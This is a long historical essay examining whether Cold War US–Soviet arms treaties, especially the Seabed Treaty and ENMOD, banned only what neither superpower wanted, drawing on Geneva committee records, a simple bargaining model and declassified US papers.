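# The charge that US–Soviet arms treaties banned only what neither side wanted

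## Who drafted Cold War arms treaties, and who was left to react?

Several arms treaties signed in the 1960s and 1970s began as agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their diplomats worked out a text in private and then brought it to a disarmament committee in Geneva, where other states could comment on it, try to amend it, and finally accept or reject it. Delegates from states outside the two alliances (Sweden, Mexico and India among them), and from some middle-sized allied states such as Canada and the Netherlands, complained that these treaties banned only what neither superpower wanted.

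Most of that argument concerns three treaties: the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Seabed Treaty of 1971, and the Environmental Modification Convention, usually called ENMOD, which restricts the use of the environment as a weapon. The UN General Assembly adopted ENMOD in 1976, and it opened for signature in 1977.

### The Geneva committee

The United States and the Soviet Union settled the committee's membership between them. In November 1961 the General Assembly urged the two countries to agree on the composition of a new negotiating body, and in December it endorsed their agreement. India's representative, Kashi Prasad Jain, recounted this history at a March 1977 meeting, recorded in the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Sixth Meeting* (1977).

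The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee first met on 14 March 1962. Its ten-member predecessor had included only the superpowers and their allies. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the new committee added eight states that declared themselves neutral or nonaligned: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. France never used its seat and China had none, so two of the five nuclear powers took no part. Membership rose to 26 in 1969, when the committee became the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (CCD), and to 31 in 1975. It kept that name until 1978, according to *Conference on Disarmament*, a short history by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

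At its first meeting, the committee decided that its chair would rotate daily among the delegations in English alphabetical order. The Soviet and American representatives would be permanent co-chairmen, who would consult the others and recommend how to organise the work. The committee had no written charter and took no votes, so every decision needed consensus.

The co-chairmanship carried rather little power on paper. Jain insisted that on matters of substance each co-chairman spoke only for his own government. A text the two had agreed on was a "Soviet-United States draft", not a co-chairmen's draft, and any other member could oppose it. He wanted the committee to reject categorically any suggestion that the arrangement reduced the other members' sovereignty. India was one of the original nonaligned eight, so the superpowers were not the only ones defending the arrangement.

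In November 1969, Nepal's delegate, Mr Khatri, told the UN General Assembly's First Committee that the two powers had turned the other members of the Geneva committee into "passive onlookers" (*First Committee, 1694th Meeting*, 1969). Nepal itself had no seat in Geneva. By his account, the Geneva committee had waited nine months while the two powers wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It then had nothing to do for four months while it waited for their seabed text. Khatri did not object to the superpowers bargaining alone over their own arsenals, which he called the only realistic approach. He proposed suspending the Geneva sessions while the two talked in Helsinki about limiting strategic weapons, and convening the larger UN Disarmament Commission in the meantime.

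I don't think the two accounts conflict as much as they seem to.

Jain's account of rights is compatible with Khatri's account of the schedule, because a delegation can keep its full right to object and still spend four months without a proposal to object to.

### From private draft to signature

ENMOD is the most complete example of the usual process. On 21 August 1975 the American and Soviet delegations tabled identical draft conventions as separate documents. For the Seabed Treaty they had tabled a single joint draft. The difference was only formal, since in both cases the two governments had finished their bargaining before other governments saw a text.

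The committee then set up a working group for 1976 to consider, in the words of a United Nations report, "any modifications that any delegation may propose to the identical texts". The superpowers' wording was therefore the starting point, and anyone who wanted a change had to persuade both of them. The group finished on 2 September 1976. The next day the committee agreed to send the draft on to New York, but the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Twenty-Seventh Meeting* (1976) shows that not all members agreed with the text. Argentina could not agree to it and spoke of a failure to reach consensus. Mexico reserved its freedom of action, and Brazil, Yugoslavia and Pakistan repeated their own reservations.

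In New York the text went to the General Assembly's First Committee, which debates disarmament and votes on drafts before the full Assembly does. Every UN member sits on the committee, and it decides by vote rather than by consensus. Mexico, Argentina, Panama and Peru put forward their own draft resolution on ENMOD, according to the UN General Assembly's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1976). The full Assembly approved the convention on 10 December 1976. Signing began on 18 May 1977, and the convention entered into force on 5 October 1978, the date in the treaty register for the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. A government that still disliked the text could decline to sign, and the treaty would not bind it.

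The yearly timetable probably helped whoever had a finished draft. The Geneva committee stopped work each autumn for the Assembly, which reviewed its progress and issued instructions for the following year. Nobody wanted to arrive with nothing to report, and in a year without a test ban or a chemical weapons treaty, the committee was most likely to bring a text that Washington and Moscow had already agreed on.

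The Outer Space Treaty took another road. Khatri listed it among the treaties that governments had concluded outside the Geneva committee altogether.

| Treaty | What it bans | How the draft reached other states |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies | Through the UN's outer-space committee, not the disarmament committee |
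| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction placed on the seabed beyond a coastal zone | As a joint US–Soviet draft, tabled in Geneva in 1969 |
| ENMOD (adopted 1976, opened 1977) | Hostile environmental modification with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects | As identical US and Soviet drafts, tabled in Geneva in August 1975 |

### Disarmament, and keeping weapons out

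Disarmament in the strict sense means getting rid of existing weapons. A non-armament measure keeps weapons out of a place or a use where there are none yet. Bulgaria's delegate, Raiko Nikolov, gave an example of each when he praised the record of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament at a meeting in March 1977. He said the Biological Weapons Convention had allowed states to withdraw a whole class of weapons from their arsenals and destroy it. The Seabed Treaty, a non-armament measure, took no warheads out of service, but Nikolov credited it with keeping the nuclear arms race out of ocean areas covering 70 per cent of the planet.

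The Soviet delegate Roshchin made a similar case for ENMOD in February 1976, arguing for a ban on hostile techniques before they became militarily feasible, according to the US State Department's *Telegram 1126 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1976).

The nonaligned critics accepted non-armament in principle. Mexico's proudest achievement in the field, the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America, which had none of its own. By late 1972 it covered more than eight million square kilometres and 140 million people, according to *El desarme y las Naciones Unidas*, the printed text of a lecture given that year by the treaty's chief architect, García Robles (2013). In that treaty, though, the region's governments were giving up an option of their own. In Geneva, the critics disputed the order of business and wanted two other measures to come first.

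One was a comprehensive test ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed in 1963 to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they could still test underground. The other was a "cut-off", a halt to producing fissile material (the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear bombs).

Alva Myrdal, Sweden's chief disarmament negotiator, explained the reasoning in a 1967 paper that the Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order* quotes at length. A test ban and a cut-off in the production of fissile material for weapons would each prevent new countries from building nuclear weapons, which was the declared purpose of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would also restrict the countries that already had them. The treaty under negotiation required sacrifice mainly from states without the bomb, and Myrdal called it "a riddle" that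 the great powers gave such an ineffective pledge priority. Sweden proposed a package that combined the treaty with the test ban and the cut-off.

Khatri also argued on technical grounds that a test ban would restrain work then under way. The superpowers were developing missiles with several warheads each and missiles to shoot down incoming ones, and both programmes needed warheads that nobody could develop without large nuclear tests. As a stopgap, he suggested that the two powers ban tests of ten kilotons or more in hard rock and suspend smaller ones for as long as the Helsinki talks lasted.

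There was also a legal argument, which Inga Thorsson, Myrdal's successor, made in *Negotiating Arms Limitation Agreements* (1983), an article for the *McGill Law Journal*. She pointed out that the preamble of the 1963 treaty commits its parties to seek an end to all test explosions "for all time", and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recalls that promise. She concluded that the United States was legally bound to keep negotiating. This argument relies rather heavily on preambles, which state aims more than they create duties. Her case is stronger on Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an operative clause that requires good-faith negotiations on ending the nuclear arms race.

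The superpowers did not reject a test ban in principle. In 1976 Roshchin insisted that every nuclear state join, because a halt by only some would give the others an advantage. France and China were absent from the committee, so this condition could postpone a ban indefinitely, as Thorsson said in Geneva the following March. East Germany's Gerhard Herder replied that her alternative, a moratorium for the two superpowers alone, would encourage the other nuclear states to step up their testing. His worry was fair, though odd given the enormous lead in weapons the superpowers already had.

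### Myrdal, Thorsson and García Robles

Alva Myrdal (1902–1986) entered the Swedish parliament in 1962 and took over the country's delegation in Geneva the same year. She also became minister for disarmament in 1967 and left in 1973, according to the Global Governance Forum's *Alva Reimer Myrdal*. *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War* (Jonter and Rosengren, 2012) describes how Sweden kept open the option of building its own nuclear weapons until it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968. That option gave her government something to bargain with when Myrdal asked what the nuclear powers would give in return for Sweden not building them.

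Alva Myrdal left the post in 1973, before ENMOD came up, and Inga Thorsson succeeded her as Sweden's negotiator. Myrdal's book *The Game of Disarmament* appeared in 1976, the year ENMOD was negotiated. In the 1950s Thorsson had led the Social Democratic women's association in opposing a Swedish bomb, against her party leadership's wishes. According to SKBL, a biographical dictionary of Swedish women, Thorsson stayed on under the new government after the Social Democrats lost the 1976 election, lost friends in the party as a result, and left reluctantly in 1982. Other Swedish diplomats often represented the country from day to day. G. Hamilton was listed first in the delegation at the meeting that sent ENMOD to New York.

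Alfonso García Robles (1911–1991) was a Mexican international lawyer who spent a decade as a senior UN official before leading the work on the Tlatelolco treaty. He shared the 1982 Nobel Peace Prize with Myrdal. From December 1970 he was Mexico's ambassador to the UN in New York, and he also represented the country in Geneva. He was foreign minister from the last days of 1975 until the presidential term ended in November 1976, a period that covered almost the whole ENMOD negotiation.

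As foreign minister, García Robles still went to Geneva to open Mexico's case in person on 17 February 1976. He ranked a test ban first and chemical weapons second, and he left his prepared text to dispute Roshchin's claim that a partial halt to testing would endanger anyone's security. On 3 September, M. Marín stated Mexico's reservation on ENMOD and referred the committee to the reasons the foreign minister had given on 26 August. By March 1977 García Robles was back as Mexico's ambassador to the committee. He told his colleagues, who were then marking the committee's fifteenth anniversary, that they had sought "genuine disarmament measures" in vain for all those years.

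## What does the charge claim, and what would prove it?

When García Robles spoke of "genuine disarmament measures", he implied that the Geneva committee had been producing measures that were not genuine. Delegates had complained about such measures since the 1960s, but not all for the same reason.

### Myrdal's paper and the speeches of 1969

The fullest early statement of the charge is *New Roads to Disarmament* (1967), a paper Myrdal gave in Warsaw, Belgrade and Zagreb. She wrote that "non-armament" was the most anyone could hope for at the time, and that it described the only agreements reached so far. Her examples were the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests and the treaty on outer space. Three further "freezes" were already under discussion: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a complete test ban, and a cut-off in the production of fissile material for weapons. Myrdal added a fourth, on the missiles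 that would carry warheads or shoot them down. The nuclear powers unconditionally supported only the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Myrdal expected the Non-Proliferation Treaty to do some harm as well. It would leave the superpowers "unhampered", and she suspected they had already begun to "cash in on their liberty" by stepping up their anti-missile systems. She also objected to their "single-minded preoccupation" with that treaty while the other items on her list went unaddressed.

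Two passages in Myrdal's paper complicate the charge. She praised the pledge to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit as one of the few times governments had acted before a technology got out of their control, so she didn't object to banning a weapon before anyone built it. She also thought that both superpowers had far more fissile material than they needed, and that halting production would be "a matter of sheer convenience" for them. Yet a production cut-off was among the measures she wanted. If the superpowers could have accepted it so easily, then being easy for them to accept can't be enough to condemn a treaty.

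By 1969 similar complaints were coming up in the General Assembly's First Committee. On 1 December India's Mr Hussain said that governments were concentrating on "non-armament measures", according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1706th Meeting* (1969). He called this "a retrograde step" from 1962, when both superpowers had submitted drafts of a treaty on general and complete disarmament. The Geneva committee had got as far as the preamble and four articles, and nobody had negotiated on the treaty since 1964. Hussain called the agreements reached in the meantime "purely preventive", and he included the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it did nothing to slow the growth of existing arsenals. World military spending had risen from $120 billion in 1962 to $200 billion.

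A week earlier, in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1698th Meeting* (1969), Mr Steiner of Tanzania had blamed the Geneva committee itself. He argued that the Assembly had told it to negotiate general disarmament, and that it had "of its own volition, altered the priorities". He thanked the superpowers for their seabed draft but called it "only an initial step" that left out much of what his government wanted, which is much milder than calling it worthless.

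García Robles did not make the charge in his Nobel lecture of 11 December 1982, though his reputation might suggest that he had. In the lecture, *The Latin American Nuclear-Weapon Free Zone* (García Robles, 1982), he said that Latin America's zone was the only one covering densely inhabited land, and that similar bans applied only in Antarctica, in outer space and on the seabed. A critic could easily conclude that the great powers had agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of places where hardly anyone lived.

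His treaty shows what he thought a non-armament measure should contain. The Latin American commission that drafted it finished the articles on verification and control first, which he said was the reverse of the usual practice. In return for the members giving up the option of nuclear weapons, a protocol to the treaty commits the nuclear powers not to use or threaten to use such weapons against them. All five nuclear powers had joined the protocol by 1982. His 1977 complaint about the committee concerned results and didn't include a theory of what the superpowers wanted.

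### Four claims that need different evidence

The speeches run together several accusations, and a document that proves one of them may have no bearing on another.

The simplest claim, the empty-ban claim, is that a treaty forbids only what its drafters had no wish to do. To test it, a historian needs papers written before the treaty was drafted. If the armed services had no programme, budget or plan for the weapon, and didn't object to giving it up, the claim looks strong. A cancelled project or a general's written protest would disprove it. The case is harder when a government doesn't want a weapon today but would want one if its rival built it first. A ban then removes a real danger even though neither side has started work, so "neither wanted it" is only half true.

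The carve-out claim assumes nearly the opposite motive, namely that a government drafting the treaty very much wanted to keep something and had its diplomats word the ban to spare it. The best evidence would be a change in wording traceable to a particular weapon or operation, ideally with a memo explaining the change. The claim fails if the drafters left an activity out because nobody could verify a ban on it, or because other governments asked for the exception. Both claims can be true of the same treaty, because its drafters may have banned activities they didn't want while exempting another they wanted to keep.

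According to the permission claim, a partial ban makes the rest of the activity lawful or respectable. Lawyers can argue about what a treaty's omissions imply, but the political version of the claim needs evidence about whether officials defended their conduct by pointing out that the treaty allowed it, and whether they did more of it afterwards. The claim is weak if other rules still prohibited the activity or if governments went on as before. Myrdal's example of anti-missile systems isn't a very good one, because the superpowers made their decisions about those systems before they had finished negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The most she could show is that they looked forward to the freedom the treaty would leave them.

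The displacement claim is that minor treaties used up the time and political pressure needed for real disarmament. It is the hardest claim to establish because it depends on what would have happened without those treaties. A memo recommending a small treaty as a way to quiet demands for a test ban would be strong evidence. So would signs that a test ban was achievable when the delegations turned to something else. The claim fails if the larger measure was blocked for other reasons, such as a dispute over inspection.

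Hussain's chronology offers little support for the displacement claim. Talks on general disarmament stopped in 1964, five years before the superpowers produced a seabed draft, so work on the seabed cannot have ended them. It may have helped keep them from restarting, which is a weaker but more believable claim. The small treaties also evidently did not prevent every larger one, since in 1972, the year after the Seabed Treaty opened for signature, the superpowers signed a treaty limiting anti-missile systems, one of the items on Myrdal's list.

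### A model of what two rivals will agree to ban

A little arithmetic helps separate empty bans from carve-outs. Suppose two rival powers are each free to carry out some military activity. For each power, *G* is what it gains from its own freedom, and *L* is what it loses from its rival's. A joint ban removes both freedoms, so it changes that power's position by *L* − *G*. A power will accept the ban if its *L* is greater than its *G*, and a treaty needs this to be true for both.

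The calculation assumes that both sides would obey the ban and that, without it, each would do whatever benefited it. The numbers below are invented, and their units are arbitrary.

| Proposed ban | A's gain | A's loss | A's net result | B's gain | B's loss | B's net result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of almost no use to either | 1 | 2 | +1 | 1 | 2 | +1 | Both sign |
| Activity useful to both, but more dangerous in a rival's hands | 30 | 50 | +20 | 30 | 50 | +20 | Both sign |
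| Activity especially useful to A | 60 | 50 | −10 | 30 | 50 | +20 | A refuses |
| Only the large-scale part of that activity | 10 | 35 | +25 | 15 | 30 | +15 | Both sign |
| Only the small-scale part of that activity | 50 | 15 | −35 | 15 | 20 | +5 | A refuses |

The top row is an empty ban. Each power gives up something worth 1 and gets a little reassurance in return.

In the row below it, the powers really do restrain each other. Without a treaty, each gains 30 by going ahead whatever the other does, so both go ahead. Each then loses 50 to the other's activity and ends up 20 worse off than if neither had started. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, and a treaty that both sides keep avoids that loss.

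The last three rows show how a carve-out arises. Power A rejects a complete ban because it gains too much from the activity, even though B would accept one. The negotiators then divide the activity by scale. They ban the large-scale part, since that leaves both powers better off, and allow the small-scale part, which A wanted to keep.

This is a good bargain for the two drafters, since the partial ban is worth 40 to them together and the complete ban would have been worth only 10. But suppose the small-scale activity would also do 80 units of harm to other countries. The calculation leaves out that harm because only A and B have to agree on a draft. The nonaligned complaint seems strongest here, because the superpowers can bargain sensibly with each other and still produce a poor treaty for everyone else.

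The model also fits Myrdal's suspicion that the military on each side kept testing nuclear weapons in the hope of a one-sided advance. If both sides expect to win the race, each values its own gain above the loss, and no ban is possible. They can't both be right, but a ban requires each to be persuaded that it might lose.

Parts of the same government can disagree about a weapon. If the navy wants one that the foreign ministry would happily trade away, it's unclear whose gain belongs in the table. The arithmetic also leaves out the permission and displacement claims, since both concern how a treaty affects activities outside its terms.

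### Does a good record of compliance prove anything?

The top two rows of the table look the same from the outside, because in both cases the two powers sign and, if all goes well, comply. Even a ban on something neither side wanted would produce a clean compliance record, so the record alone doesn't prove that a treaty works, though diplomats often cite it as proof.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument about treaties in general. They were answering what they called the "managerial school", whose members, among them Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, had found that states usually keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. Downs and his co-authors accepted these findings but drew a different lesson, arguing that states comply so well because most treaties require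 "only modest departures from what they would have done" anyway.

They compared this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting the music budget has hurt the orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts the mistakes. The numbers are about equal, although her orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, so she concludes that rehearsals don't matter. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras have switched to easier music. States likewise choose what their treaties require, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect someone to break.

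Downs and colleagues used the term "depth of cooperation" for the equivalent of musical difficulty, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so Downs and colleagues suggested estimating it from the situation when states signed, or from the trend in the years before. In the table above, depth corresponds roughly to the gain each power gives up, which is 1 under the empty ban and 30 under mutual restraint.

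Depth matters because deeper treaties create more temptation to cheat. In one worked example, two countries each start with a tariff of 100 per cent and agree to lower it. If the treaty cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, a threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to stop both from cheating. With bigger cuts, the reward for cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even a threat to end cooperation for good will support a cut of only about 37 per cent. The same reasoning applies to arms treaties. If two hostile powers sign a ban with hardly any inspection, they probably saw little temptation to break it. This evidence isn't conclusive, since they may also have trusted their satellites to detect violations.

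The record of US–Soviet agreements partly supports the critics. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, apart from those the Soviet Union was already building, and allowed more missiles on submarines. Its 1979 successor, SALT II, required real cuts in launchers and bombers but let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent, as both sides already planned.

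Later treaties made deeper cuts. One eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and START cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues hesitated to credit even these treaties, because the Soviet system that would have built the missiles was collapsing. They said that doing so would be like measuring NATO's success by comparing German behaviour during and after the Second World War.

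They also pointed to the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, which was the most ambitious arms agreement of its time and was violated the most. The United States, for instance, converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000.

The managerial school reasonably replies that compliance can also come from good design. Its members recommended procedures for settling disputes, money and technical help for states that struggle to comply, and above all openness, because a government that expects to be caught has less to gain from cheating. In the model, inspection can make cheating unattractive even when the forbidden activity was worth 30 to each side. A strict treaty with good inspection could therefore have the same compliance record as an empty treaty without inspection.

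Compliance figures cannot settle this disagreement, and Downs and colleagues admitted that trying to work out states' underlying preferences leads to circular reasoning. For the Cold War treaties, declassified papers can supply the missing information by showing what officials wanted before they signed. Even if officials wanted very little of what a treaty banned, that alone would not condemn the treaty. Downs and colleagues saw nothing wrong with shallow agreements, but they objected to treating the success of these agreements as evidence that deeper ones would be just as easy.

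### The charge of collusion

As reviewers understood it, Myrdal's book *The Game of Disarmament* also accused the superpowers of working together against everyone else. Joseph Kruzel, reviewing it in *Slavic Review*, described her "game" as a vicious and cynical one in which the superpowers "conspired to institutionalize the arms race". By his account, she thought half-measures gave an illusion of progress while the competition continued.

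Kruzel, who taught at Duke University, found this much too simple. He wrote that Myrdal allowed no doubts or dilemmas, which gave the book "a certain theological elegance" but left her with no answer to anyone who thought the world more complicated. He pointed out that the aims of arms control can conflict, since a policy that makes war less likely may make it more destructive if it comes. He also complained that she blamed Washington at least as much as Moscow and almost ignored the contrast between American openness and Soviet secrecy, which he thought limited what the two could agree on more than almost anything else.

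If he was right about secrecy, some weak treaties can be explained without a conspiracy, because the Americans could not safely sign a strong treaty they had no means of checking. Kruzel did accept one of her themes, that the nonaligned governments had deferred to the superpowers for too long and ought to take a larger part.

Kirkus Reviews' starred 1976 review of Myrdal's *The Game of Disarmament* was much friendlier. Its anonymous reviewer repeated without objection that the superpowers "connive" to keep the weapons build-up going, and quoted Myrdal's description of SALT I as "a mutually agreed continuation of the arms race". The figures that Downs and colleagues collected twenty years later support that description of the limits on offensive missiles, but not of the anti-missile treaty signed alongside them. The reviewer also warned that Myrdal alluded to the terms of treaties without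 explaining them. That is a serious weakness in a book arguing that the treaties were hollow, because readers need the terms to judge the argument.

Mary Kaldor gave a gentler interpretation in *The relevance of Alva Myrdal to our current conundrum* (June 2026). According to Kaldor, Myrdal saw the arms race as a "mutual enterprise". Kaldor's favourite of Myrdal's metaphors was two Vikings tied together by a belt and destined to fight a duel. The Vikings are enemies who can't get away from each other, rather than partners plotting against the spectators. Kaldor was hardly a neutral judge, since Myrdal was her first boss when she started her career at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI in 1967.

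The 1967 paper is closer to Kaldor's version than to Kruzel's. In it, Myrdal wrote of getting "the two giants released from the fetters of their single combat position" and said she simply failed to understand their choice of priorities. She may have grown angrier as the next nine years passed without the test ban she wanted.

None of the four claims depends on collusion. In the model, A and B each pursue their own interests and arrive at an empty ban or a carve-out, and neither has to wish other countries harm. Private drafting doesn't prove a conspiracy, because rivals often need privacy to make concessions. To support an accusation of collusion, a historian would need evidence that the two governments agreed to use a minor treaty to hold off demands for a larger one.

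## Did the Seabed Treaty ban anything a superpower wanted?

The Seabed Treaty is a convenient first test of the charge because much of the American government's private argument about it is now public. According to the *Preface* to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States* volume of arms control papers for 1969–1972, the reviewers who declassified the volume withheld no document in full, cut a paragraph or more from twelve, and made smaller cuts in five. There is no comparable Soviet collection, so historians have to infer Soviet motives from what Moscow's diplomats proposed and what they gave up.

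### Two drafts in the spring of 1969

In the late 1960s many governments expected companies to start exploiting the deep ocean floor, and they wanted to reserve it for peaceful purposes. Both superpowers endorsed the phrase "peaceful purposes". The Soviet Union took it to exclude all military use, but the American representative told a UN committee in August 1968 that it did not rule out military activities in general, and that any specific limits would need a separate agreement.

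The two governments turned these positions into treaty language the following spring. On 18 March 1969 Soviet diplomats submitted a draft in Geneva that would have banned every military use of the seabed more than twelve miles from shore. The American draft, submitted in May, covered only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, but applied from three miles out. Adrian Fisher, who presented it, told the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee that the Soviet text amounted to complete demilitarisation.

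By October the two delegations had agreed on a joint text. The Soviet delegate Roshchin and his American counterpart, James Leonard, explained it to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in speeches printed in its *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1969).

| | Soviet draft, March 1969 | American draft, May 1969 | Joint draft, October 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
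| What it bans | All military use | Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction | Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and facilities specifically designed for them |
| Where the ban begins | 12 miles from shore | 3 miles from shore | 12 miles from shore |
| How parties check | Inspection of installations | Observation | A "right to verify", without access to installations |

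The treaty followed the American position on which weapons to ban and the Soviet position on how far from shore the ban would begin. Instead of the wider ban it wanted, Moscow accepted a paragraph in the preamble in which the parties promised further negotiations.

The Soviet draft's total ban would have removed a large American advantage and probably a much smaller Soviet one, although the draft looks like the more generous of the two. The US Navy relied on listening devices on the ocean floor to track submarines. SIPRI's *The militarization of the deep ocean* described how the navy combined them with attack submarines and aircraft to form a barrier that Soviet submarines had to cross to reach the open ocean. This tactic worked only against a country whose geography restricted its access to the open ocean, so the Soviet Union could not use it against the United States. In the model of what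 two rivals will agree to ban, seabed listening is the activity "especially useful to A", which A refuses to give up.

### What the treaty forbids and what it leaves alone

The final treaty follows the October draft on weapons and distance. Its parties promise not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on or under the seabed beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone, or to build anything there "specifically designed" for storing, testing or using them. Leonard explained that the ban covered nuclear mines anchored to the bottom and launchers designed for nuclear weapons, even if those launchers could also fire conventional ones.

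The treaty leaves several things alone:

- **Missile submarines.** Leonard told the committee that a submarine would not violate the treaty even if it was anchored to the seabed or resting on it.
- **Conventional weapons.** SIPRI described CAPTOR, a deep-ocean mine that the US Navy was developing, which was really a torpedo in a capsule that could seek out a submarine.
- **Submarine-detection equipment and other military installations.** In 1968 the US Navy began a twelve-year programme of deep-ocean technology, whose planned projects included manned stations on the seabed.
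- **The coastal zone.** Within twelve miles of its own shore, a country may place even nuclear weapons on the seabed without breaking this treaty.

### What the Pentagon wanted to keep

In March 1969 several agencies prepared issue papers for the new Nixon administration. *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)* forwarded them to Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser. The papers give arguments for and against each course, so a statement in them isn't necessarily an agreed finding.

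In the internal US debate, supporters of a seabed treaty argued that the United States had "no present plans or programs" for nuclear weapons on the seabed and that such weapons did not seem worth their cost. Opponents accepted the point about current programmes but objected to the risk to "possible future US strategic nuclear programs". The claim about current programmes is probably true, since opponents accepted it even though it helped only the supporters' case.

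The opponents wanted to keep the option because the United States might one day need the seabed to protect part of its nuclear force, and it was ahead in marine engineering. The Soviet Union had more than twice as much land for deploying missiles, but the United States had much easier access to the deep Atlantic and Pacific. The opponents also feared that limits on the seabed would lead to limits on the water and air above it, where American ships and aircraft needed to move freely.

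On 11 April Kissinger (1969), in *National Security Study Memorandum 41*, gave the agencies a week to study whether a treaty was in the country's interest and to produce complete alternative drafts. Two members of his staff then briefed him on the remaining disagreements. *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin of the National Security Council* explained that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, would say that the treaty was not in the national interest. The Chiefs' staff expected the president to overrule them and had prepared four fallback demands: that the ban cover only weapons fixed in place, begin three miles from shore, exclude a matching band off other countries' coasts, and include no provision for inspection.

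The Chiefs wanted the three-mile line mainly to protect the US position in negotiations over the law of the sea. The United States would accept twelve-mile territorial waters, which would take in more than a hundred straits, only if other countries guaranteed passage through straits. The Chiefs did not want to concede twelve miles in an arms treaty before they had that guarantee. The May draft used the three-mile line, but the Chiefs lost the point in October.

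Keeny and Halperin did not think any of the four demands was of overriding importance. They predicted that if the United States began by proposing to ban only fixed weapons, it would end up also banning those that crawl along the bottom, in return for a Soviet retreat on other military activities. This is close to what happened. The joint draft covered "any objects with nuclear weapons", and the exemption Leonard described was for vehicles that could travel in the water above the seabed. Britain's Lord Chalfont still asked the co-chairmen to say outright whether the draft covered "creepy-crawlies".

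The Chiefs largely prevailed on inspection. The Soviets had proposed inspection, so the Americans were asking for less than their rival would accept. One reason, given in the March papers, was that inspection could compromise detection equipment the United States already used. Leonard gave different reasons in Geneva on 16 October. He said that entering a seabed installation would be "impractical and unnecessary", because it would be dangerous at great depth and anyone could recognise a nuclear installation from outside.

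American intelligence analysts had been less confident than Leonard. According to the March papers, the analysts estimated in August 1968 that inspection might be necessary to confirm that weapons were present, and that the chance of detecting untended nuclear mines in enclosed seas would be minimal. Leonard had a partial answer, since he was talking about deployments large enough to matter militarily, and the analysts thought the United States could probably find those in the open ocean before many became operational. But he did not give his audience the reason that probably mattered most to the navy.

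The papers support the carve-out claim well. American officials wanted to protect particular equipment, the Chiefs asked for treaty language to do so, and the final text contains no right to enter an installation.

The American papers support the claim that the treaty banned only what neither side wanted, with a qualification. The United States had no programme for the weapon it gave up, but its most senior officers opposed giving up the option. For the Soviet side there is only indirect evidence. SIPRI reasoned that the proposal to outlaw nuclear mines was itself perhaps proof that the military had little interest in them. It would be circular to cite that low interest as evidence that the treaty was empty, because it was inferred from the proposal to ban the mines. The American papers provide independent evidence, but only about the United States.

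### Why Washington wanted a treaty at all

The Americans had other reasons to spend months negotiating about a weapon of apparently little interest. On 12 March Smith (1969), in another *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*, told Kissinger that the seabed was the only item in Geneva that "appears to be negotiable". Two further motives were tactical. His agency thought a draft treaty was the only effective answer to the Soviet proposal, and officials wanted to keep the UN's 42-member Seabeds Committee, where the United States had less control, from taking over the subject.

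There were also security arguments for the treaty. Neither superpower would have to guess what the other had hidden on the ocean floor. The March papers also mention that less advanced countries might place crude nuclear devices on the seabed for blackmail in a local conflict. By this reasoning, the treaty restrained third parties more than the superpowers, although a country planning such blackmail could decline to sign.

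The most damaging passages concern the comprehensive test ban (CTB). One argument for the seabed treaty was that it would give the Geneva committee "a suitable subject for debate" and could reduce pressure for agreement on harder issues "such as a CTB". The companion paper on testing recommended restating American support for a test ban in a low-key way. It said that this would probably not start negotiations and that meanwhile "we can work to focus attention on other arms control issues". It added that if the Soviets unexpectedly accepted inspection, technical disputes would let the Americans control the pace of talks well enough to keep testing until it suited them to stop.

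Officials wanted to test the warhead of the Spartan anti-missile system and find out whether the Poseidon and Minuteman missile warheads could withstand X-rays from a nearby nuclear explosion. Only an underground nuclear blast could produce X-rays strong enough for this.

That memo comes close to proving the displacement claim, but it is better evidence of the motive than of the effect. It listed arguments, including the objection that India, Brazil and Sweden would keep demanding a test ban whatever happened on the seabed, and they did. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (1970) shows India's delegate pressing for one in the middle of the seabed negotiations, on the ground that the average number of tests had gone up since the partial ban of 1963. The test ban also faced a separate obstacle, because the Americans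 insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union and the Soviets refused them.

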